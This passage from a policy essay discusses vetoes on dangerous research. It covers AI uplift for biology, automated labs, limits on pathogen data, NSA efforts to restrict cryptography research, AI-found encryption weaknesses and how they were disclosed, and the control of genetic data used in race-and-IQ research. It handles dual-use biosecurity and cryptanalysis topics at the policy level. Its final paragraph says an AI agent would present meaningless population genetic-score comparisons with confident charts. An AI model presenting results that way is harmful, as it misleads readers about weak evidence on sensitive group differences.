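More recent tests do not settle this disagreement. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a developer of open-weight models, describes a small trial in which novices used AI to plan dangerous laboratory work but did none of it. Reflection notes that such a test cannot measure practical skill, and its own laboratory trials are still at an early stage. The trials have also focused on novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people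 with some university training in biology may gain more, because they ask better questions and can evaluate the answers. There are far fewer such people than novices, but enough to matter. Repeating the 2025 trial with current models and some trained participants would therefore be valuable.

### Laboratories that need fewer hands

Automation could make the novice's lack of skill irrelevant. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) reports on a visit to an autonomous laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots have replaced the benches. The machines are meant to take over researchers' most laborious work. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the company, told Riddle how strange it was to first see a lab notebook entry that an AI model had written.

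Such laboratories are not yet the norm in biology. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which AI designs experiments and people carry them out, and treats fully automated laboratory work as a later possibility. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents already do better than the median expert on some laboratory automation tasks. Besides giving robots instructions, agents have to interpret raw results, which is difficult because experiments fail and images are often ambiguous. To measure how well agents do this, OpenAI published a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*.

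Remote laboratories may not make a veto harder to enforce. Their customers need no skill to have robots run an experiment, but the operator can see what they want and refuse. Automated laboratories are expensive, so there will probably be few of them for some time, which would make them a chokepoint like DNA suppliers. Screening is harder for a DNA supplier when a remote laboratory places the order, because the supplier sees a well-known laboratory and not the customer behind it. Rules for remote laboratories should therefore require the operator to check its customers and the purpose of their experiments. If people can eventually afford their own robots, this chokepoint will weaken, much as benchtop DNA synthesizers weaken controls on DNA suppliers.

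### Restricting data about pathogens

Governments could also act earlier, on the data that AI models learn from. In February 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* keeping most biological data open but controlling access to a narrow set. They were mainly concerned with new data linking changes in a pathogen's genes to dangerous traits, such as spreading easily. A model trained on enough of this data might predict which changes make a virus more dangerous. Approved researchers could still use the data, as they already can with much genetic data about patients.

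The idea has some support from practice. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes from across all of life, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, and the model performed poorly on those viruses. But this offers limited protection, because the data are public and Evo 2 is an open-weight model that others can train further. A control on the data itself would cover every developer. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats biological data as a separate part of prevention, alongside AI models and synthesis screening.

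Supporters of open science object that fast, free sharing saves lives. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and companies began designing vaccines within days. Restrictions could also favor rich institutions that can handle the paperwork over scientists in poorer countries, where many outbreaks begin. Scientists without access could not check published results.

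These objections are strong against restricting genomes, which health officials need during an outbreak and which are mostly public already. They are weaker against the narrow proposal. Measuring how hundreds of mutations affect a virus takes a lot of slow laboratory work, so few groups hold such data when it is new, and they can decide whether to release it. That control would lose much of its value if models learned to predict the results from data that is already public. The restrictions would also need frequent review, because officials who fear blame for a disaster have an incentive to keep widening them.

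### Which sciences have a step that a veto can control

An experiment that creates a dangerous organism requires material, a place to work and skill. A fairly small number of companies supply much of the synthetic DNA. AI has weakened the skill barrier somewhat, but someone still has to turn a design into physical material. The evidence therefore supports controlling the experiment, provided that the rules cover every supplier, which NSTM-6 does not yet do.

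Nuclear weapons research has a better chokepoint, because enriched uranium and plutonium are much harder to make than DNA. Advanced computer chips, which few companies can produce, are a comparable chokepoint for research into more capable AI. Chemistry is harder to control, since many ingredients of toxic substances also have ordinary industrial uses and many suppliers. Cooling the planet through solar geoengineering would take a fleet of aircraft that other countries would notice, but a small release needs only a balloon. Trials on people need participants, and most also need a hospital or university whose ethics board can refuse approval.

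Other research doesn't depend on an order that a supplier can screen. Someone who looks for patterns in existing data about people needs only the data, so a veto has to work through whoever controls access to it. Mathematicians and theoretical physicists often need nothing beyond the published literature and a computer. Research on encryption is similar, except that a successful attack can be ready to use as soon as the calculation is finished.

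## Attacks on encryption: research without a laboratory

Research on encryption needs no physical material that a government could withhold to stop it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, has tried to restrict such research twice, in the late 1970s and in 2026.

### The NSA and the academics

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on codes, and did it in secret. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The next year, three researchers at MIT put the idea into practice with RSA, an encryption system that is still widely used. The NSA feared that foreign governments would learn to make codes it could not read.

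In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break arms-export law by presenting cryptography papers at international meetings. The agency said he had acted on his own. Hellman still took part in a conference that October, but on a lawyer's advice he gave the talks himself while the two students who had worked on the papers stood beside him.

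In 1978, the NSA had secrecy orders put on two inventions, including a cipher device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida could have gone to prison for discussing his own work. The government lifted both orders within months, after public protests. Two years later, the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that it would not pay for part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman objected, fearing that the agency would then control his results.

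The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted legal power to review papers before publication. But the Justice Department had advised in 1978 that using export rules in this way was an unconstitutional prior restraint, so Inman turned to persuasion. At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought together a study group of academics and an NSA lawyer. In 1981, the group recommended a voluntary scheme:

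1. The NSA would tell researchers which subjects concerned it and invite them to send in their manuscripts.
2. It would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
3. An author who disagreed could turn to a five-member advisory committee. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser the other three.
4. Neither authors nor publishers had to do what the agency asked.

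Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought any restraint would damage research and leave civilian computers less secure.

Some researchers did send in papers, and the agency asked for changes to only a few. But authors gained little from the scheme and faced no penalty for ignoring it. Cryptography also grew into an international field, and the NSA had no influence over most foreign researchers. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Xerox agreed, but someone with a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. By then the government relied mainly on export controls, which restricted encryption software more than ideas.

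### What Anthropic found about lattices

RSA and similar systems rely on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the factors of a very large number. A large quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one yet, but spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once somebody does. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography.

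Two of the main replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a spot is easy on a sheet of graph paper but apparently very hard in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM uses this kind of problem to let two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA uses it to prove who sent a message. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company. Most of that traffic also uses an older algorithm as a backup.

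On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers reporting results by an internal version of Claude. One gives a new method for attacking some lattice systems with a quantum computer. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed the results. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the new attack needs far more computation than earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. Using it to break even the weakest versions of the two standards would take vastly more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The attack matters because the computation it needs grows more slowly than experts had expected as certain lattice systems are made larger, and the panel thinks somebody will soon improve it. The panel advised organizations to continue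 switching to post-quantum cryptography and to combine systems that rely on different mathematics. Three days later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

Anthropic showed the results to several members of the panel on November 16. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company also told the US government before publication. In the two weeks before publication, people on social media falsely claimed that RSA had been broken. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) recounts that some of the early talk probably came from people misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were hiding major discoveries. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out that the panel's website also fed the speculation by promising a statement.

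Publishing was a fairly easy choice here because nobody can carry out the attack, and cryptographers now have time to find out whether a better version would threaten the standards.

### The weaknesses that nobody has published

Two days after the lattice papers, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

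On December 3, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the agencies meant a discovery separate from the lattice results. Many people had assumed the two were the same. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but would not say which algorithms it affects. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and the centre kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems.

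Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods. They now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

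Although the names of the affected algorithms were withheld, experts still tried to guess them. On the day of the announcement, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the NSA's new advice with its earlier recommendations. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that a common form of elliptic curve cryptography, which protects many websites and messaging apps, was probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), The New York Times later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the findings did concern elliptic curves. Neither company has confirmed this.

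So anyone with enough expertise to attempt an attack could probably work out where to look, while many people who run ordinary systems could not tell whether their systems were exposed. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes people online fearing that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Once the agencies had decided to warn the public, naming the algorithms would probably have done more good than harm.

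### A pause on the question itself

The US government has also tried to stop the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the AI companies to pause it, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei was not sure that every company had stopped. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Anthropic had held back since October, Google almost stopped in November, and OpenAI paused too.

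The NSA is now considering longer-lasting rules. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* carries the Reuters report, which is also based on unnamed sources. The proposals go much further than the 1981 scheme:

| | 1981 scheme | Proposals reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Academics with a paper to publish | AI company staff and users of commercial models |
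| Step of research | Publication | Asking and analyzing, as well as what happens to the findings |
| The NSA's role | Suggests changes to manuscripts | Gets a first look at significant findings |
| Condition for doing the work | None | A security clearance, for sensitive work |

In 2026, the NSA apparently halted some of the most advanced research on codes with a request to a few companies. The best of this research now relies on models that only those companies have, so AI has made it possible to block research at its first step. The NSA could not have done this in 1981, because it had no way to stop a mathematician from thinking about codes.

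This chokepoint may not last long, because open-weight models are catching up. The pause was also incomplete as it took effect. According to the Times report, OpenAI largely reproduced Anthropic's October finding in November, after Anthropic had stopped.

*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. Their best argument is that cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. If honest researchers cannot use the best models for this, the world will move to new standards that nobody outside a few companies and governments has tested properly. The review panel used AI models to improve Anthropic's lattice attack and estimate the resources it requires. At least five panel members work at institutions outside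 the United States, and a clearance requirement might exclude them.

### Lessons from software flaws

Software companies have long dealt with a similar problem. Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days. The deadline matters because some makers used to leave known flaws unrepaired for years. Unlike a veto, coordinated disclosure lets the research continue and sets an end date for the secrecy.

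Temporary secrecy can work even for a flaw that affects most of the internet. In 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found such a flaw in the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. Several companies secretly prepared repairs and released them on the same day in July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the details for a month, but one of them publicly worked out the flaw after 13 days. By then, many operators had installed the repair.

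Weaknesses in encryption are harder to handle this way. No single maker owns an algorithm, and thousands of organizations may have to replace it, sometimes in bank cards, cars or satellites that they cannot easily update. Replacing it doesn't protect messages that a spy has already copied. Publishing a weakness doesn't guarantee a quick response. In 2005, researchers published a weakness in SHA-1, an algorithm that helps computers check that files and websites are genuine. Many organizations were still using it in 2017, when a team from Google and a Dutch research institute demonstrated a practical attack.

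A 90-day deadline would therefore be too short for an attack on widely used encryption. A reasonable compromise is to name the affected algorithms early, publish the method much later, and set a date for reviewing whether it should stay secret.

### Will somebody else find it soon?

The case for secrecy depends on how long the secret will last compared with how long the repair will take. Secrets have lasted for very different lengths of time. A mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented the equivalent of RSA in 1973, about four years before the MIT team. In 1974, IBM researchers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers but kept quiet at the NSA's request, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. The Times report suggests that in 2026 a second company needed only about a month to reach the same result as the first.

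Suppose the chance that somebody else finds a weakness stays the same from month to month. If finding it takes *T* years on average and the repair takes *R* years, the chance that the repair comes first is e^(−*R*/*T*).

| Average time until somebody else finds it | Repair takes 1 year | Repair takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 94% | 72% |
| 4 years | 78% | 29% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3 months | 2% | Almost 0% |

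These figures are illustrative, and they probably make secrecy look worse than it is. OpenAI is one of the best-equipped AI companies in the world and reported its finding to the government, so its speed does not show that a hostile group could do the same. An attacker might also need enormous computing power to use what it found. But the table shows why faster repair helps more than stricter secrecy when AI makes discovery quick.

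Somebody could also steal the secret. The NSA knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and used it for spying. Its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in 2017, and attackers soon used it in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it.

Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, but the argument is still good. However, it applies only to stopping the research, not to keeping a working method secret for a while. Even a few months of secrecy could protect many people if organizations use the time to replace vulnerable encryption.

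### Who decides for everyone?

So far, two companies and the US government have decided what the rest of the world may know about these weaknesses. The companies had no duty to consult anyone else who relies on the encryption. The British government heard through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Most other governments presumably learned from the news.

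The NSA has a conflict of interest because a weakness that endangers Americans may also let it read foreign messages. The US government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to reveal such flaws or keep them for its own use. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that "the scales are tilted" in this process. He wants NIST to replace the NSA as the government's voice on encryption, and he wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk publicly.

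AI companies have conflicts of interest too. They can use a dramatic discovery to advertise their models, but an awkward one might bring regulation or lawsuits. Independent cryptographers have less at stake, and CIRG was set up to advise on this kind of disclosure. But the panel can only assess what a company chooses to show it. Its members have asked AI companies to share which attacks they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent, so that failed attacks can help people choose which systems to trust.

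## Genetic and cognitive differences between human groups

Research on whether some races, or one sex, are naturally less intelligent can do harm as soon as people believe the answer, even if it is wrong, whereas a weakness in an encryption system does no harm until somebody uses it. This research needs no dangerous material, so people who want to restrict it have had to work through journals, funders and the institutions that hold genetic data.

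### What genetics shows about groups

Average scores on cognitive tests differ between some groups, such as Black and white Americans. Genes account for part of the difference in scores between individuals, but that doesn't mean they explain the gap between the groups. If a gardener sows the same mixture of seeds in two pots, one with good soil and one with poor soil, the plants within each pot will differ in height because of their genes, but the difference in average height between the pots will come from the soil.

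In *BGA Statement Against the Misuse of Behavioral Genetics Research* (2025), the Behavior Genetics Association condemns the use of its field's results to support mistaken claims about group differences in behavior. It explains that racial and ethnic categories do not map accurately onto genetic differences, and that people within one population differ from each other genetically much more than populations do. The American Society of Human Genetics took a similar position in 2018.

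Much of the confusion comes from polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Most of the data behind these scores comes from people of European ancestry. The underlying studies mainly find markers that lie near the variants affecting the trait, and how closely a marker tracks its variant differs between populations. The scores can also reflect effects of the environment. If people with a certain ancestry tend to go to better schools, researchers may mistake genetic markers of that ancestry for causes of learning.

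In 2018, a team led by the psychologist James Lee built a genetic score for education from data on 1.1 million people of European ancestry. It accounted for about 11% of the variation in years of schooling among white Americans in one survey, but less than 2% among African Americans. Using such scores to compare the averages of two populations is even less reliable. Scores for height once seemed to show that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern ones. Most of that evidence disappeared in 2019, when two teams repeated the analysis with data from a more uniform British sample.

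Geneticists have no sound evidence that genes explain the gaps in average test scores between human groups. These groups differ in wealth, schooling and how others treat them, which can all affect how children develop.

### Kitcher's argument

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1997 that scientists should not pursue some of these questions, and he developed the argument in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. He thinks that scientists can find the truth, but that moral concerns should affect which truths they look for. In the opening chapter, *Unacceptable Images*, he rejects both the idea that science is a pure search for truth and the idea that it is propaganda for the powerful.

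Kitcher imagines a society in which one group is worse off, partly because people used to think its members were naturally unsuited to certain roles. Few people still say so in public, though some believe it. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Evidence for the old belief would revive it, while evidence against it would do little to remove what is left of it.
2. If the belief revived, the group's lives would get worse. For example, governments might cut programs that help its members.
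3. The evidence would probably be indecisive, so that a fair reader would give the belief about a 50% chance of being true.
4. Most people are so biased toward the belief that they would treat this evidence as near proof.
5. The group can therefore expect to lose from the research and has no real prospect of gaining from it.
6. People should not do things that are likely to make the worst-off even worse off, so scientists should not do this research.

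The bias can greatly change how likely people think a claim is. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose people give a claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should raise the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. If they treat the ratio as 10, they will arrive at odds of 10 to 9, or 53%, and think the claim is more likely true than false. They might also discount evidence against the claim, treating a ratio of ½ as 0.9.

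| Evidence that people see | Fair reader's belief | Biased reader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One study for the claim | 18% | 53% |
| One study against it | 5% | 9% |
| Both studies | 10% | 50% |

The two studies cancel out for a fair reader, but a biased reader who sees both goes from thinking the claim is unlikely to being undecided, so even a balanced debate would do damage.

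Kitcher considers whether a right to free inquiry overrides all this. He answers that respecting a right imposes burdens, which society should share fairly. Where free inquiry would unfairly burden people who are already disadvantaged, he writes, "there can be no right to free inquiry". In *The Limits of the Rights to Free Thought and Expression*, Emerick (2021) likewise denies that anyone has an unlimited moral right to pursue any scholarly question.

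Even so, Kitcher opposes a legal ban. If a government banned research on race and IQ, people would suspect it of hiding an unpleasant truth, and the researchers could present themselves as heirs of Galileo. He thinks withdrawing public money would probably backfire in the same way. He doesn't expect appeals to conscience to work either, because the scientists most attracted to the subject are the least likely to accept his premises. So he would rather study when open debate works and what makes it fail.

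### Testing the premises

Kitcher's conclusion follows from his premises, but the argument needs all of them to be true. His best evidence is for the fourth premise. Since the skull measurers of the 19th century, many scientists have accepted claims of natural inequality until others showed how weak the evidence was, and then new versions of the claims have appeared. He admits that proving the first two premises would take a lot of detailed sociological work.

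He also has a good answer to the comparison with Galileo. Galileo contradicted what nearly everyone around him believed, so his audience was biased against him. Someone who claims that one race is less intelligent contradicts what officials and academics say, but agrees with what many other people privately think.

Academics may be biased in the opposite direction from the public. *Science Is Not Always “Self-Correcting”* (Cofnas, 2016) complains that scholars often reject theories of group differences on moral grounds, before looking at the evidence. If Cofnas is right, experts may underrate the same evidence that the public overrates. The public's bias could still do harm, but people would find it harder to trust experts who try to correct it.

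*Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* argues that some of Kitcher's key premises are unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* answers him with Helen Longino's view that scientists can overcome bias by criticizing each other's assumptions, and *Science, Biases, and the Threat of Global Pessimism* adds that this requires scientists with diverse interests and backgrounds. These are good proposals for improving science, but they do less to address the fourth premise, since a claim can spread on social media long before its critics have finished examining it.

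A more practical problem is that a moral argument restrains only the people it persuades. If careful researchers avoid a subject, careless ones will write a larger share of the papers about it. Kitcher recognizes that the enthusiasts will not stop, but he doesn't consider how much worse the evidence could become if only they continue.

His argument has one advantage over most of the vetoes in Sinsheimer's tradition, because it implies when the veto should end. The reason for restraint would disappear if people came to weigh the evidence fairly, or if a method could give a decisive answer. But nobody regularly measures how fairly people weigh the evidence, so scientists would have to guess when that had happened.

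### Kourany's case for restriction

Janet Kourany goes further than Kitcher. In *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (2016), she starts from limits on research that scientists already accept and argues for tighter restrictions on studies of cognitive differences by race and gender. She worries that while scientists spend years refuting a claim, the public can regard a stereotype as scientifically plausible, and legislators may act on it.

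In *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research*, Silk (2019) uses the example of domestic violence to explain the egalitarian standard she wants scientists to follow. Under this standard, a researcher who compares Black and white communities should highlight what they have in common and try to explain any differences by social causes such as poverty and racism. The researcher may consider race as an explanation only if the social explanations fail.

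Requiring researchers to rule out social explanations before they consider genetic ones is partly good method, because they know that poverty and discrimination exist and can measure them. But it is unclear when social explanations would count as having failed. Researchers can always propose another social cause that nobody has measured, so the rule could become a permanent ban on genetic explanations. The rule guards well against wrongly blaming genes, but researchers following it would be slow to correct a wrong social explanation.

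The evidence of direct harm is mixed. In a 2006 experiment that Kourany cites, women did worse on a math test after reading that genes explain sex differences in mathematics than after reading that experience explains them. This fits a larger literature on "stereotype threat", the idea that reminding people of a stereotype makes them perform worse. But when Flore, Mulder and Wicherts tested this on more than 2,000 Dutch high school students in 2018, they found no effect on girls' math scores. The case for restriction is therefore more convincing when it relies on harm through discrimination and policy, which has many historical examples.

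### The case for asking

In 2009, *Nature* published a debate on whether scientists should study race and IQ. The psychologists Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams argued that they should, although neither believed that genes explain the gaps between groups. They worried that when editors, funders and colleagues treat a question as improper, science begins to resemble religion. They also thought scientists had learned a lot about the environment's effect on intelligence by arguing with people who disagreed.

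The neuroscientist Steven Rose replied that the question was not a proper scientific one. He argued that society chooses which groups to compare, and that nobody asks whether people in north Wales are cleverer than people in south Wales, even though the two populations differ slightly genetically. He thought people asked about race only because of racism. Scientific American's *Should Research on Race and IQ Be Banned?* asks what good could come of such research and quotes Noam Chomsky's view that a correlation between race and IQ would have no scientific interest.

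Rose was right that politics makes some comparisons seem interesting. But a question with a bad origin can still have a true answer, and researchers who want to reduce a gap in test scores need to know its causes. His objection is a stronger argument against looking for a genetic explanation than against studying the gap at all.

James Flynn, a political scientist, had the best evidence that the debate did some good. In a letter to *Nature* a few weeks later, he asked critics whether they would wish the research undone. Arthur Jensen had claimed in 1969 that genes partly explained the IQ gap between Black and white Americans. While trying to answer him, Flynn discovered that average IQ had been rising by about three points a decade. Genes cannot change that fast, so the environment must have large effects. In 2006, he and William Dickens estimated that Black Americans had gained four to seven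 IQ points on white Americans in 30 years.

Flynn's work is a problem for Kitcher's claim that the disadvantaged have nothing to gain from such research. Some American courts now correct for rising scores when a defendant's IQ could decide whether the state may execute him. Someone might have noticed the rise without Jensen, since the test data already existed, but Flynn, who opposed Jensen, did learn something important by taking a disputed question seriously. His finding did not depend on genetic comparisons between races, though, so it doesn't show that such comparisons would be useful.

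In *Research on group differences in intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Nathan Cofnas predicted that scientists would soon identify many of the genetic variants behind individual differences in intelligence, and said these might be unevenly distributed between populations. He thinks society should prepare for this possibility, and he warned that policies based on a wrong account of the gaps between groups might fail.

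The journal *Philosophical Psychology* published the article with a note in which its editors said that readers should dispute such positions rather than disregard them. Other scholars objected that Cofnas had presented the evidence selectively, and a petition called for an apology, a retraction or resignations. The journal did not retract the article. The campaign probably brought it many more readers than most philosophy papers get, much as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* did for the hydrogen bomb article.

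Part of Cofnas's prediction has come true, because geneticists have now linked thousands of variants to education and test scores. But finding more variants has not made comparisons between populations reliable, which supports Kitcher's premise that the evidence would be indecisive. Cofnas makes a stronger case that people should work out the moral questions in advance. Equal rights should not depend on a finding that all groups have the same average ability, and philosophers can argue this without new genetic research.

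Tezuka (2026), in *The Equality Paradox*, argues that suppressing research on group differences causes discrimination, because people who assume that every group has the same average ability will conclude that successful groups got ahead unfairly. People do draw this conclusion, but it can be answered without genetic research, by pointing out that groups can differ in average achievement because of family expectations or which people chose to emigrate.

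### What editors and funders can stop

In August 2022, the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* issued guidance on papers about human groups. If a paper undermines a group's dignity or rights, or assumes that one group is superior to another, the editors may ask for changes, reject it or retract it. The journal said that publication can harm people indirectly, for instance by stigmatizing a vulnerable group, and that this harm may sometimes outweigh the benefit.

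The psychologist Steven Pinker called the journal an enforcer of a political creed and said he would no longer review for it, publish in it or cite it. He asked how readers could know that its editors had judged papers by their truth. This objection has a mathematical basis. If a journal published every study that found no genetic difference and rejected every study that found one, the likelihood ratio of each published study would fall toward 1, and even honest studies would provide almost no evidence for equality. The guidance doesn't go nearly that far, but readers cannot see which papers the editors rejected.

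Heather Douglas told New Humanist that journals may sometimes stop considering research that links IQ to race, as long as the rule is precise and open to challenge. The 2022 guidance is public, but a term like "dignity" gives editors a lot of discretion. Rejecting papers for weak evidence would be easier to defend and would exclude most of the worst work. Kitcher's critics and supporters could both accept a stricter standard of proof for claims that may do serious harm.

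Funders can refuse to pay for this research, but analyzing existing data costs little, and some private donors want the work done. The Pioneer Fund, an American foundation with a history of promoting eugenics, has paid for much of it. Public funders' priorities can also change. In 2025, NIH canceled hundreds of grants, including many on gender identity and on differences in health between racial groups, though it restored many of them after a court ruling. Stopping research on the social causes of such differences could also make the evidence more one-sided, because a genetic explanation seems stronger when the alternatives go untested.

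### How researchers got the children's data

The people who control genetic data have a more direct veto, since a researcher cannot connect genes with test scores without records of both. NIH keeps such data in restricted databases. A scientist and her institution must apply to a data access committee to get it, according to the Federal Register (2026).

Some of these databases also restrict which questions researchers may ask. The All of Us Research Program's *Policy on Stigmatizing Research* (2020) covers NIH's largest collection of genetic and health data. It prohibits research, or even a "question", that could promote discrimination or loss of status, whether or not the researcher intends this. That definition of stigmatizing research is so broad that it might cover a study showing that an embarrassing disease is more common in one group. The January 2025 version keeps the definition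 and calls for punishing "bad actors, as appropriate".

Such rules failed badly in the case of Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University. McIntire (2026) used court records and interviews to reconstruct the case for The New York Times in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*. In 2018, Pesta asked NIH for data on about 9,500 children from a Philadelphia study, saying he wanted to compare brain size and cognitive ability in men and women. A graduate student who worked with him had suggested in an email that this would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race and intelligence.

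NIH approved the request. Pesta analyzed the data on a computer at home and uploaded some of it to a foreign laboratory without permission. In August 2019, he and three others published a paper claiming that genes probably explained why people of mixed race with more European ancestry scored higher. The data did not include the families' income, and their only measure of social background was the parents' education.

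The next month, NIH ordered Pesta to stop and began an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still open, it gave him data from a second study, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study of more than 11,000 children. In 2021, NIH suspended his access for three years, its most severe penalty up to then. His university fired him in 2022. He sued, claiming it had punished him for his views, but a federal judge found it had fired him for misusing the data, and an appeals court agreed in November 2025. Pesta denies misleading NIH and says he wanted to help Black people by finding the cause of the gap.

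The data stayed in use anyway. McIntire counts at least 16 papers by members of the group, and posts based on them have reached millions of people. The study's scientists dispute part of this in *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*. They say that Pesta published nothing using ABCD data, and that the person he shared it with posted the results mostly on blogs and preprint servers and in obscure outlets. Their reply corrects the account of who wrote the papers, but it doesn't show that the data was safe. They also concede that access controls cannot prevent people from misinterpreting data.

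The children gave their DNA for certain purposes, and people who wanted to use it for something else had to deceive the institution looking after it. The families were not told at first, partly to avoid drawing attention to the claims. Several told McIntire that they would never have taken part had they known. Their complaint is a better basis for a veto than a general fear of what research might find, because a court can judge a broken agreement without deciding which questions are too dangerous.

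It is uncertain how often such agreements fail. McIntire found records of at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which people got or used NIH genetic data improperly or left it open to theft. NIH approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, so there was less than one recorded incident per thousand approvals. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, warned in 2025 that NIH lacked the resources to monitor all downloads and might be missing violations.

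### The costs of controlling data

Stricter control also slows useful research. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) reports that the institution had paused its scientists' access to restricted NIH data while more than 25 internal teams worked on 110 security requirements.

James Lee, who led the 2018 study of education, has accused NIH of withholding data when it thinks a project may stray into forbidden subjects. Jerrard (2026), in *The Activist Veto*, quotes Lee's argument that education and intelligence affect the risk of many diseases, so blocking research on them also hinders medicine. This is a fair objection to blocking all research on intelligence. A committee could allow a study of education and heart disease while refusing one that ranks races, but it would have to rely on applicants to describe their plans honestly.

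Restricting data on minorities could also hurt them, because genetic tools work best for people of European ancestry, whom researchers have studied most. The All of Us database now contains more than 535,000 whole genomes (NIH, 2026), and its focus on underrepresented groups should help correct this bias (Pharmacy Times, 2026). But that diversity also makes the data attractive to people who want to rank groups.

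The political will to use these controls can also change. McIntire reports that soon after President Trump took office in 2025, NIH removed references to skin color, ancestry and ethnicity from one database's description of stigmatizing research. Security rules have meanwhile become stricter. A draft policy from NIH (2025) would require controlled access for genetic data and head scans from NIH-funded research, unless participants had explicitly agreed to open sharing and the risk was very low. For other data, officials would consider whether people might use it to discriminate or cause "group harm". Data already shared could stay as it was.

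### When anyone can analyze the data

AI weakens these controls most where the data is already public. Geneticists publish the formulas for many polygenic scores, and the 1000 Genomes Project has put genomes from 26 populations online. Anyone can ask an AI agent to calculate each population's average score for education. The result would be close to meaningless, for the same reasons the comparisons of height were wrong, but the agent would present it with charts and a confident explanation.

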